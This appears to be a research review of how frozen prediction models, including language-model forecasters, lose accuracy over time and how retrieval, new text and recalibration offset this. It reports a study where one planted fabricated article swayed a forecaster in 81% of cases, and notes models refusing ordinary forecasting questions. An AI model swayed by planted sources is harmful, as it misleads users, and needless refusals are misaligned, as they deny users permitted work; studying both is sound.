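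The old model's average score of 72.9% on mortality is imprecise because its score varied by about nine points between training runs. The inputs were codes for diagnoses and treatments, and American hospitals switched to a new coding system in October 2015, in the middle of the test period. Some of the apparent drift may come from this switch, as with the laboratory codes for kidney function.

Wild-Time is a poor guide to how often frozen models lose much accuracy, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a rainfall task because the drop was too small. A model trained on weather from October 2018 to April 2019 was right 46.1% of the time over the following four months, against 47.6% for a model also trained on data from those months. They left out a task on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because the drop was too sudden. The correlation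 between predicted and measured strength was 0.36 for a model trained on data from 2013 to 2016 and tested on the next four years, against 0.72 when the training set included newer data.

Yao and colleagues tried 13 methods of making better use of old data, including several designed to find patterns that hold in every period, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. Developers can still avoid some of the loss in accuracy. They commonly hold back the most recent records to tune a model, so the model learns from older ones. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports better results on later data from dividing the same past records differently.

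### The range of losses

The table below lists the cases with a usable number. Most rows compare an old model with a newer one on the same later cases. The Facebook experiment instead compared different test days, and the X-split Argus figure shows a shrinking lead over another system. The table leaves out the study by Vela and colleagues because its headline figure doesn't measure the size of the accuracy loss.

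| Domain | Age of the frozen model | Metric | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission (Yao and colleagues) | Up to 6 years | Accuracy | None; the newer model was 4.2 points worse |
| Personal loans (Shoeibi and colleagues) | 3 years | Brier score | 0.0076 |
| Rainfall (Yao and colleagues) | Up to 4 months | Accuracy | 1.5 points |
| Land use (Yao and colleagues) | Up to 2 years | Accuracy | 3.7 points |
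| News categories (Yao and colleagues) | Up to 3 years | Accuracy | 7.7 points |
| Yearbook portraits (Yao and colleagues) | Up to about 40 years | Accuracy | 12.6 points |
| Drug binding (Yao and colleagues) | Up to 4 years | Correlation | 0.37 |
| Ad clicks, Criteo data (Liu, Zou and colleagues) | Up to 2 days | AUC | 0.24 to 0.37 points |
| Ad clicks, Facebook (*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*) | A week instead of a day | Normalised entropy | About 1% |
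| Ad clicks, X-split Argus (Ploshkin and colleagues) | Up to 4 days | Lead in normalised entropy | About 0.05 points a day |
| Ad clicks, Yandex (Ovchinnikov and colleagues) | 6 months | Reduction in log loss per click | 3.40 points |

Dividing each model's performance loss by its age and averaging the results would give a meaningless number, because accuracy, AUC and log loss are different quantities with no fixed conversion between them. A model can keep its AUC while its probabilities become badly wrong, as in the hospital studies of calibration drift. The rates differ even between the two click experiments that use the same metric, normalised entropy, with a daily loss roughly three times as large at Facebook in 2014 as in X-split Argus.

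An average across studies would also reflect how researchers chose their cases. Wild-Time included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance, while Vela and colleagues excluded data with abrupt changes. Advertising companies study data freshness because they already suspect that fresh data is worthwhile.

Accuracy also doesn't fall at a steady rate within a single domain. The yearbook models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, even though the models were ten years older by then. To account for uneven periods, *Drift Happens* (2026) trains models up to many different dates and averages their accuracy at each distance from the end of training. This separates a model's age from the difficulty of any one period, but the resulting curve still applies only to one task and one kind of model. Companies set retraining schedules model by model. Meta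 (2025) describes different freshness requirements for its generative models, the models that pick out candidate items and those that rank them.

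## How much accuracy does a frozen language-model forecaster lose?

Large language models learn mainly from text rather than a table of past cases, and one frozen model may have to answer questions about elections, share prices and baseball. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. In the best-known test of how accuracy changes as these models age, accuracy on true/false questions about the news fell by 14 percentage points over five years. Much of that fall probably occurred because the questions changed and because the models could no longer have read the answers in their training data. The few experiments that compare older and newer versions of the same model on the same events have found that the older versions lose little or no accuracy, but these experiments cover only financial forecasts.

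### Five years of questions from the news

The 14-point fall comes from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?*. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they chose six articles from American outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. A language model turned each article into questions that someone could have asked before its publication, for a total of 16,783 true/false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions with four options. One question was which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024.

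Dai and colleagues put the questions to eight models in three settings:

- with no documents
- with five news articles retrieved by matching words in the question, all published before the answer was known and, in some runs, before an earlier fixed date
- with the article that contains the answer

Without documents, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. These are drops of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline figures express as relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%. Guessing would score 50% on true/false questions and 25% on multiple choice, so by the end the average model was about as accurate as guessing on the former but still far better on the latter.

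The table shows multiple-choice accuracy without documents for the five models with a known cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 (%) | 2021 (%) | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
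| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.3 |

Retrieved news helped some models. Mixtral-8x7B improved steadily as the articles came closer to the date of the answer. But Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieval than without it. Even with retrieval, accuracy declined over the years, whatever the date limit on the articles.

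Most models scored close to 90% when they were given the answer, but accuracy still declined over time for most of them. Dai and colleagues infer that the models' internal representations of language and the world had gone out of date, and they call for continued training on new text, which need not involve scoring forecasts against outcomes.

The inference is shaky because this setting tests reading rather than forecasting. If more of the later questions were ambiguous or had wrong recorded answers, even a perfect reader's score would fall. Four people who checked a sample of 60 questions against the benchmark's quality criteria agreed with one another only modestly. The model used to write the questions also changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in autumn 2024. A better test of the explanation would compare how well a model trained up to 2024 reads articles from 2023 and from 2020. If it did worse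 on the 2023 articles, the model's age would not be the reason.

### Lost hindsight

A question about March 2021 is a forecast for a model whose training data end in 2020, but a model trained up to 2024 may simply know the answer. Suppose a model has read the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share g of the others right. Its accuracy is

m + (1 − m)g.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of questions from its training data (m = 0.3) and forecasts the rest with 55% accuracy (g = 0.55). Its overall accuracy is 68.5%. On questions about events after its training cutoff, m is zero and accuracy falls to 55%. This 13.5-point loss is about as large as the whole true/false decline in Daily Oracle, but the model's forecasting ability hasn't changed. Retraining could not restore those points in real use, since no training data contain the answer to a question about next month.

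GPT-4's results fit this account. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 15 points between 2022 and 2024, as the questions moved past its April 2023 cutoff. GPT-3.5 lost 1.3 points on the same questions. If the questions had just become harder, both models should have done worse, although GPT-3.5 was weaker and had less accuracy to lose. GPT-3.5 also gives the benchmark's cleanest measure of ageing, because all the questions from 2022 to 2024 postdate its stated cutoff. Its true/false accuracy fell by 3.3 points over that period.

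Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured the effect of hindsight more directly, with nine newer models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff, the models' Brier scores averaged 0.11. On questions that resolved after every cutoff, they averaged 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two sets, so the later questions were not much harder.

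The jump also came at different times for different models. GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's dropped at its own cutoff a few months later. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions from after both cutoffs.

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't fully solve this problem. When Li and colleagues instructed the models to use only what was known before January 2023, the gap closed by just 48%. The models' written reasoning usually didn't mention later events, but their forecasts still benefited from knowing the outcome.

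The other option is to discard suspect questions. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) did this in *WORLDREASONER*, a benchmark of resolved questions with dated evidence. They gave each model the same 120 questions without documents, then removed every question that opened before that model's cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy on all 120 (%) | Accuracy on those left (%) | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
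| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 108 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 55 |

The two DeepSeek models lost 7.1 and 10.6 points of accuracy, and GPT-5.4 lost over 16. These figures imply that GPT-5.4 got about 83% of the removed questions right and 53% of the rest. Only 55 questions remain, so its accuracy on them is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but the 30-point gap is too large to be chance.

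Chi and colleagues attribute the gap largely to memorised facts. That can only be part of the explanation, because they filtered questions by opening date, and most questions in the benchmark resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after all of these cutoffs. If the stated cutoffs are right, GPT-5.4's training data could not have included the answers to those questions. It may have included useful news coverage published while the questions were open. The questions may also have been easier, for example if they asked whether something unlikely would happen by the end of the year. The filter shows how much the choice of questions can make a recent model look better, but it doesn't separate memorisation from the other possible causes.

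### Where a model's knowledge really ends

These comparisons also depend on knowing the cutoff, and the dates developers state are only approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish a cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, so it doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the main training run and leave out examples of preferred answers that were collected afterwards and contain later information. Some developers, including Mistral, give no date at all.

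OpenAI's documentation gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date, which is a firm upper limit unless someone adds newer facts to the model's instructions.

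A model's knowledge can also become sparse well before its official training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the known end of the training data for 13 models with estimates drawn from their behaviour. Estimates based on how well the models predicted sample text were off by 2.71 years on average. For OLMo-7B, whose training data run to early 2023, the estimate was early 2020. Estimates based on the verb tenses that the models associate with different years were off by 0.85 years.

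These errors distort the curve of a model's accuracy over time in opposite ways. Leaked information from after the cutoff makes accuracy seem to decline slowly just after that date. Thin coverage of the final months makes accuracy fall before the cutoff. Dai and colleagues saw such an early fall in several models. They were able to compare the yearly decline before and after the cutoff in ten cases, covering five models and two types of question, and it was steeper after the cutoff in six and gentler in four.

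### Refusals and changing questions

Some of the errors models made on Daily Oracle were refusals to answer. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B declined to predict on roughly 10% to 30% of the true/false questions, more often in later years, and Dai and colleagues marked each refusal as wrong. In 2024 their average accuracy was 41% and 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without these two models, the average decline in true/false accuracy between 2020 and 2024 falls from 11.9 points to 9.5. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy still declines when they exclude refusals, so refusals account for only part of the decline.

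A change in question difficulty is harder to rule out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 points lower on multiple-choice questions from 2023 than on those from 2021, even though all of them predated its training cutoff. All five models in the first table did worse on the 2023 questions, including two trained on data up to 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because training data contain unusually large amounts of text from before September 2021 and many websites have since blocked web crawlers, but harder questions would produce the same pattern. Neither explanation has much to do with freezing the model, and both would also apply to a newer one.

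A fixed model's score can rise or fall on newer items. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer items in the SCIDOCA dataset but better on newer items in StreamingQA. The weights were the same throughout, so age alone can't explain both trends.

Daily Oracle's mix of topics stayed fairly stable over the five years, which counts in its favour. But when Dai and colleagues repeated the test on true/false questions from forecasting sites, they found no clear trend. They attribute this to noise, which is plausible because the filtered set averaged only 26 questions a month before October 2022. So the smooth decline they report rests on questions that a language model wrote from news reports.

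Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on Daily Oracle's multiple-choice questions, gave it no documents, and tested it on later questions. It scored up to 80%, higher than the best yearly average of any model that Dai and colleagues tested. Such a weak model was probably picking up clues in the wording. That makes the benchmark's accuracy levels hard to interpret, but the clues would affect the trend only if they changed over time.

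Paleka and colleagues also estimate, subjectively by their own account, that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would say no, but Dai and colleagues had the question writer produce equal numbers of true and false answers, so saying no to every such question would score about 50%. We should therefore expect a model's accuracy to slide towards 50% once it can no longer answer from news in its training data, however good it is at forecasting.

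### An experiment that would isolate the cost

The cost of freezing is the difference between an old model and an otherwise identical newer one on the same questions. Let L(c, t, e) be the average Brier score of a model with cutoff c on questions from period t, given evidence e. If c₁ is the earlier cutoff and c₂ the later one, the cost is

L(c₁, t, e) − L(c₂, t, e), with t after both cutoffs.

Daily Oracle instead follows one model as t changes, which mixes the model's age with hindsight and the difficulty of the questions.

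For language models, a developer would train several versions with the same design, amount of text and later tuning, but different training cutoffs. The forecasting questions would open at least a few months after the latest cutoff, and every version would receive the same stored documents. The developer would then repeat the test without documents to learn how much of the accuracy gap between versions came from stale knowledge, which the documents can correct, and how much came from misread evidence or outdated base rates.

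If the difference between two versions' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, the experiment would need only about 400 independent questions to estimate the average difference to within about 0.01. In practice it would need more, because questions about the same election or war are not independent.

### The closest tests so far

Finance researchers have built suitable models, because testing a trading strategy on past data requires forecasters trained only on earlier text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two series of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. They made each version by training the previous one on another year of text. They then used each version to convert company headlines from 2008 to 2023 into lists of numbers, and used those numbers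 to predict the next day's share returns.

The forecasts were judged by the Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy, roughly its average return divided by the volatility of that return. Performance was consistent across the whole series. A language model trained only on text through 1999 could still extract the relevant information from headlines written a decade or more later.

But only the language model was frozen. Every month, He and colleagues used the latest share prices to re-estimate the regression that turned the numbers into predicted returns. The experiment suggests that the language model can stay old while a much smaller component learns from fresh outcomes, but it can't show what happens if both stay old.

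In a follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) removed the regression and asked different versions directly whether a headline was favourable or unfavourable for a company's share price. Using the latest version available at the time gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, only slightly better than the average version. That average includes versions trained on text from after the headlines, so the gap does not reflect age alone. They had also taught every version to follow instructions using only examples that required no knowledge from after 1999, and they suspect that this blurred the differences between versions.

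The most recent test had a similar result. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, trained yearly versions of a small model on transcripts of calls in which executives answer analysts' questions. Newer versions forecast share returns no better than the version available at the time, at any horizon from the next day to the next quarter. This is fairly strong evidence because the newer versions had the added advantage of being trained on text from the period they were forecasting. Brini also cites a study of news and next-day returns that found no evidence of a gain from replacing one year's model with the next.

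New text did help with other tasks. In one series, where each version was trained further from the last, a version that had read calls from the test year was better at finding the passage that answered an analyst's question. Brini trained a control version for just as long on text it had already seen and found no such gain, which ruled out longer training as the cause. The 2024 version also forecast earnings surprises better, but on calls that no version had read, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

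Share returns are unusual to forecast because prices already reflect most public information, so what remains to predict is the reaction to the day's news. Forecasts of whether a bill will pass or a government will fall may depend more on recent political history, which an old model lacks. The models in these experiments are also tiny by current standards, while those in Daily Oracle date from 2023 and 2024.

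*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has more suitable questions and models. It stores evidence so that different models can replay the same forecasting task, and its questions begin in March 2026, after the listed cutoff of every model it tests. These models include GPT-5.4 (August 2025), GPT-5.5 (December 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (February 2026). However, if GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts better than GPT-5.4, the reason could be its six extra months of text or the many other improvements between the two models.

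Comparing models from different companies is no better, because differences in how the companies build them can easily hide any effect of age. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how models from several companies interpret earnings calls, and notes that each model's cutoff is almost perfectly tied to its identity, which makes the effect of the cutoff hard to separate from other differences between the models. An OpenAI model and a Mistral model with the same cutoff agreed no more closely with each other than they did, on average, with a Google model whose cutoff was 15 months later. A clean measurement would need a developer to train otherwise identical models on data ending at different dates.

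## Can retrieval, new text or recalibration replace training on outcomes?

A developer with an ageing forecasting model can't wait for the results of that experiment, but has cheaper options than outcome-scored training, which rewards predictions for matching what later happened. Retrieval is the most useful of these options and supplies much of what a frozen model lacks. Bots that combine commercial language models with search now forecast about as well as professional human forecasters. But some of those bots use recent models, and two of the other options usually need fresh outcomes, though far fewer than retraining does.

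| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves | Do fresh outcomes enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Missing facts | Outdated links between evidence and outcome, and misleading pages | As news in the input |
| Recently resolved cases in the context | An outdated rate for one kind of event | Rare events and slow outcomes | Yes, in the input |
| Further training on new text | Missing facts and background | Everything after the new cutoff | As reported in the text, without scoring any forecast |
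| Recalibration | Probabilities that are generally too high, too low, too timid or too bold | The ranking of cases, and changes that affect only some of them | Yes, if the developer fits the correction to them |

### How much search recovers

The simplest way to measure the value of retrieval is to run the same forecaster with and without it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. Search improved the average Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140 on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions.

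The gain depended on how the model searched and which search provider it used. The model scored 0.1140 when it chose its own queries and followed up on what it found. With three queries fixed in advance, it scored 0.1174 with the same provider and 0.1217 with a weaker one, which was hardly better than no search. This may explain why some earlier studies found that search did not improve forecasting.

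A live test in August 2025 found a much larger gap between forecasts made with and without search. Alur and colleagues ran the system on open prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Part of the gap probably comes from which markets close quickly. A market on whether something will happen by December can close in August if it happens, so the 64 may well include many events that would surprise anyone who had missed the recent news. Across 1,750 open markets, search reduced the average squared difference between the forecast and the market price from 0.0910 to 0.0522.

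Some search results contain other people's opinions. On the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, a model without search scored 0.116. Adding the market price to its input improved this to 0.103, while search without the price gave 0.085 and both together gave 0.075. The price alone closed about 42% of the gap between no search and search, because it already reflected news that traders had read.

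In tests on past questions, a search engine may return pages written after the event, which can reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the event. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five warnings of such leaks, the average score worsened by only 0.55%.

A closed archive removes most of the remaining doubt. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight recent models 287 yes-or-no questions as if the date were 1 July 2026, after all of their training cutoffs. In one setting, the models could search only an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before that day. In the full setting, they could also search the live web, while another language model screened out later information.

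Wang and colleagues report a rescaled score, 100(1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. The results for five of the eight models, converted back to Brier scores, are as follows.

| Model | No retrieval | Archive only | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
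| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.233 |

The archive alone gave about four fifths of the full gain on the rescaled score, averaged over all eight models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a frozen predictor with controlled inputs, because a developer can inspect and filter an archive before the predictor reads it. The archive fell short mainly on technology, health and culture. Questions in those areas are often about whether an announced product launch, drug approval or film release will happen on schedule, and the best evidence may be on a company's or regulator's website.

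Retrieval also brought the better models roughly level with the market. Without retrieval, every model did worse than the market price on 54 questions listed on Polymarket, a large prediction market. With access to the archive and the web, six of the eight came within three points of the price on the rescaled score, some above and some below.

Retrieval still left plenty of error. Averaged over the models, it moved forecasts on 41 questions from worse than a 50% guess to better, and did the reverse on 11. Forecasts on another 76, about a quarter of the total, were worse than a 50% guess with or without retrieval. Retraining would not necessarily fix those 76. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% is wrong one time in five, and scores 0.64 each time. In some cases the whole public record was mistaken. For example, every published box-office forecast for one film overestimated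 its opening, so retrieval could only return overestimates.

Retrieval helps much more with facts that have already been published. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Disabling search on the questions about the United States and Canada raised the error rate by 31 to 46 percentage points, though the models still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Forecasting takes more than looking up news, but the result shows how much a search tool can make up for stale knowledge in a model whose weights never change.

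Over 70% of the chatbots' errors occurred because they found the wrong page or no useful page. In another 8%, the model had relevant evidence but relied instead on its own reasoning or what it had learned in training. This second kind of error could become more common as more of a frozen model's training goes out of date, though Suzgun and colleagues did not compare models of different ages.

### Models that misuse the evidence

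Retrieval improves a forecast only if the model then moves its probability in the right direction and by about the right amount. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news item. They asked each model for a probability before and after it saw the news, then checked whether the change (up, down or none) matched the change in the human crowd's forecast. The best model matched the crowd 35% of the time, about what random choice among three labels would achieve. When they asked only for the direction, the best model reached 49%. Supplying the whole sequence of news items instead of only the latest one reduced that to 44%.

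These results are weak, but the models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and were given only a title and headline. The crowd may also have moved for reasons unrelated to the chosen article.

Small models can even get worse when they receive the right document. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave factual questions to models with up to 8 billion parameters. When given a passage that contained the answer, a 7-billion-parameter model got 42% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided wrong. With ordinary retrieval, which often returned unhelpful passages, that figure was 51%. The model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong unaided when given the right passage.

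Answers had to match the expected words exactly, and giving credit for wordy or partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The loss of known answers is also somewhat exaggerated, because a question counted as known if the model answered it correctly once, and any change to the prompt would have eliminated some of those successes. Even so, ordinary retrieval lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy by about three percentage points, and perfect retrieval would have raised it by only about four.

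All the larger models that Wang and colleagues tested gained from retrieval, so this problem seems to shrink as models become more capable. Among those models, the gain was closely related to the number of pages a model opened per question (a rank correlation of 0.83), but only weakly to its accuracy without tools (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without retrieval, but it opened less than one page per question and gained less than most. With only eight models these correlations are rough, but they suggest that having a model search more can recover some of the lost accuracy.

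A forecaster that relies heavily on retrieved evidence also inherits its faults. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) examined Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that answers open-ended questions about future events in a few words. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, even as one possibility among several, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Not all of that gap can be attributed to retrieval, since an outcome that the press is already discussing is probably easier to predict.

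Sarfati and colleagues then added one fabricated article to the real ones for each of 489 questions. On 81% of them, the model shifted its forecast in line with the fabricated article and cited it. The model's developer had already trained it by reinforcement learning on resolved questions, but that training had not taught it to distrust a plausible source.

Retrieved pages may also quote the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose a predictor starts from even odds, reads the news about a bill and publishes a 70% chance that it will pass. A newspaper reports the figure, and the predictor later retrieves the article. If it treats the article as independent evidence, as strong as everything it had read before, its odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9, or about 84%, even though nothing has happened in the legislature. Developers of forecasting tests already block prediction-market websites to prevent models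 from copying the price, and a developer could similarly filter out a predictor's own forecasts.

This feedback makes the forecast worse and could make the predictor more influential, if legislators take the rising number seriously. But it does not by itself reward influence, because the weights stay the same whether or not the bill passes. A forecast that helped to cause its own success is rewarded only if someone uses the outcome to train the predictor or to choose between versions of it.

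### Recent results as evidence

Even with perfect retrieval, a forecaster may apply an outdated rate, like the one that still gives bills a 60% chance after committee when only 35% now pass. The developer can put a list of recent votes into its context. If the forecaster simply uses the share of the last n bills that passed, the average penalty from chance variation in that share is

p(1 − p)/n,

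where p is the true current rate. For p = 0.35, this comes to 0.0091 with 25 votes and 0.0023 with 100. The price of the old rate was 0.0625, so on average even four recent votes would be a better guide than the old rate.

If the rate had not changed, a forecaster that dropped a correct 60% and relied on the four votes instead would worsen its average score by 0.06. Taking a weighted average of the old rate and the rate in the new votes limits the error whether or not the rate has changed, and a language model may do something like this without being told to. But small models perform poorly on sequences of news items, which is a reason to count the votes in ordinary software and give the model the result.

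It is less clear how much this helps with the mixed questions that forecasters face. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a 2026 survey of people who built bots for Metaculus tournaments, compared their methods with their scores in the spring season. Bots that looked up similar questions or markets tended to do better (a correlation of 0.34), whereas those that estimated base rates explicitly and rigorously did no better than others (0.02). The survey covered about 40 bots and tested 33 features, and no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. Perhaps the models already use reasonable base rates without explicit instructions. It may also be hard to find 25 comparable cases for a question such as whether a particular company will go public by March.

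Slow outcomes, such as loan repayments, limit this repair as much as they limit retraining.

Recent results placed in a model's context are outcomes that the model may have influenced. If a bank's high interest rates pushed up defaults, a model that reads the default records will forecast more defaults, and the bank may raise its rates again. A feedback loop can therefore form even when the model's weights are frozen. But the model has received no reward for causing defaults, and deleting the records from its context removes their effect completely, which is harder to do after retraining. This protection weakens if a developer tries many prompts or sets of examples and keeps whichever scored best on recent outcomes, because the developer is then using outcomes to select the model's behavior without changing its weights.

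### Training on new text

Continued pretraining means training a finished language model further on its original task, predicting the next word, using newer documents. This puts current facts and background into the weights, so the model can use them without first retrieving the right document.

TiC-LM, a 2025 benchmark for this kind of updating, uses 114 successive snapshots of the public web. Models that continued training on each new snapshot while revisiting older data predicted held-out general web text about as well as models retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation. Revisiting older data was important for general web text, because models otherwise forgot what they had learned, but it was less important in some specialised domains, where material changes in different ways. One mixture of old and new text therefore won't suit every domain.

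A model that predicts new text better doesn't necessarily forecast better. In the financial tests by He and colleagues and by Brini, newer text improved forecasts of share returns little or not at all.

New text also contains outcomes. A model trained on an article reporting that a bill passed learns that it passed, and it learns roughly how often bills pass from thousands of such articles. An earlier version of the model may have influenced some of those outcomes. But this training rewards the model for predicting the words of the article and does not score its earlier forecasts.

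A developer can use the same news report as background reading or as the source of a correct answer, and only the second use is outcome-scored training. The questions used to train Eternis-Forecaster, for example, came from a dataset built from news reports, with the reported event as the correct answer. A company that says it updates its forecaster "on recent news" could mean either use.

New text also only postpones the problem. A model trained through June still needs retrieval to learn what happened in July.

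### Correcting the probabilities

A recalibration layer takes the probability p from a frozen model and returns a corrected probability q. The common method, Platt scaling, has two parameters:

log(q/(1 − q)) = a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b.

The log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The parameter a moves underconfident forecasts away from 50% if it is greater than 1, and overconfident forecasts toward 50% if it is between 0 and 1. The parameter b moves all forecasts in the same direction, up or down.

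Alur and colleagues used the simplest version, with b = 0 and a fixed at √3 (about 1.73), a value they took from earlier work on combining forecasts. It turns a 70% forecast into 81% and a 30% forecast into 19%. On ForecastBench, this improved the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain somewhat smaller than the gain from search. Fitting the parameters to outcomes from the same benchmark gave 0.1071, only slightly better. Fitting them to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, worse than with the fixed value.

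More than nine tenths of the available gain needed no fresh outcomes, because the correction addressed language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, which has little to do with a model's age. A fixed correction can still go out of date if newer models have less of this tendency. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts towards the extremes tended to score lower than the rest (a correlation of −0.30). The result was not statistically significant, but it is a good reason to recheck the correction whenever the underlying model changes.

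When the LendingClub default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, a lender who had forecast the old average for every borrower would have needed to set b to about 0.50, with a left at 1, to correct for the drift. That value of b would raise a 10% forecast to about 15% and a 30% forecast to about 41%. As with the constant that Shoeibi and colleagues chose, finding that value in practice requires recent outcomes.

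Fitting a and b to those outcomes is training on a small scale. The developer chooses the values that bring past forecasts closest to what happened, as in a logistic regression with one input. The underlying model stays frozen, but the predictor, including the correction, has learned from outcomes. If the lender's own prices caused some of the defaults, b will include that effect and raise the next round of forecasts. Two numbers are enough to sustain this feedback loop, but they can't store a method for influencing particular borrowers, so training has much less to reward than in a network with billions of weights.

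Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of cases, because a higher p always gives a higher q as long as a is positive. A model that has lost its ability to tell risky patients from safe ones will therefore not regain it. Recalibration also applies the same correction to every case. A shift of about −1.02 would turn the outdated 60% forecast for bills that have cleared committee into the correct 35%, but it would create an error of the same size in a second legislature where 60% still pass. A developer can fit a separate correction for each group, but each correction needs outcomes from its own group, and with enough groups this becomes ordinary retraining.

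In Rahman and Tabassum's loan comparison, yearly recalibration gave only a little over a quarter of the benefit of yearly retraining.

A correction can use more information than the model's final probability. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two frozen general-purpose models to estimate whether a forecast would prove correct. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 28.7 percentage points to 5.4 for one model and from 25.5 to 10.2 for the other. Unlike Platt scaling, a probe can also change the ranking of forecasts, and the ranking clearly improved for one of the models.

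The language models' weights did not change, but each probe learned from 3,945 resolved questions, with three attempts at each. Calling such a system frozen would be misleading, because although nearly all its parameters are fixed, its confidence comes from a probe trained on outcomes. If those questions were resolved before the predictor's release, its forecasts could not have influenced them. Its forecasts could influence the training data if the probe were later refitted on outcomes from the period when people were acting on them.

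### Fixed models against professional forecasters

The best argument for these substitutes is how well the resulting systems perform. In Metaculus's FutureEval contest, bots compete against one another and against a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

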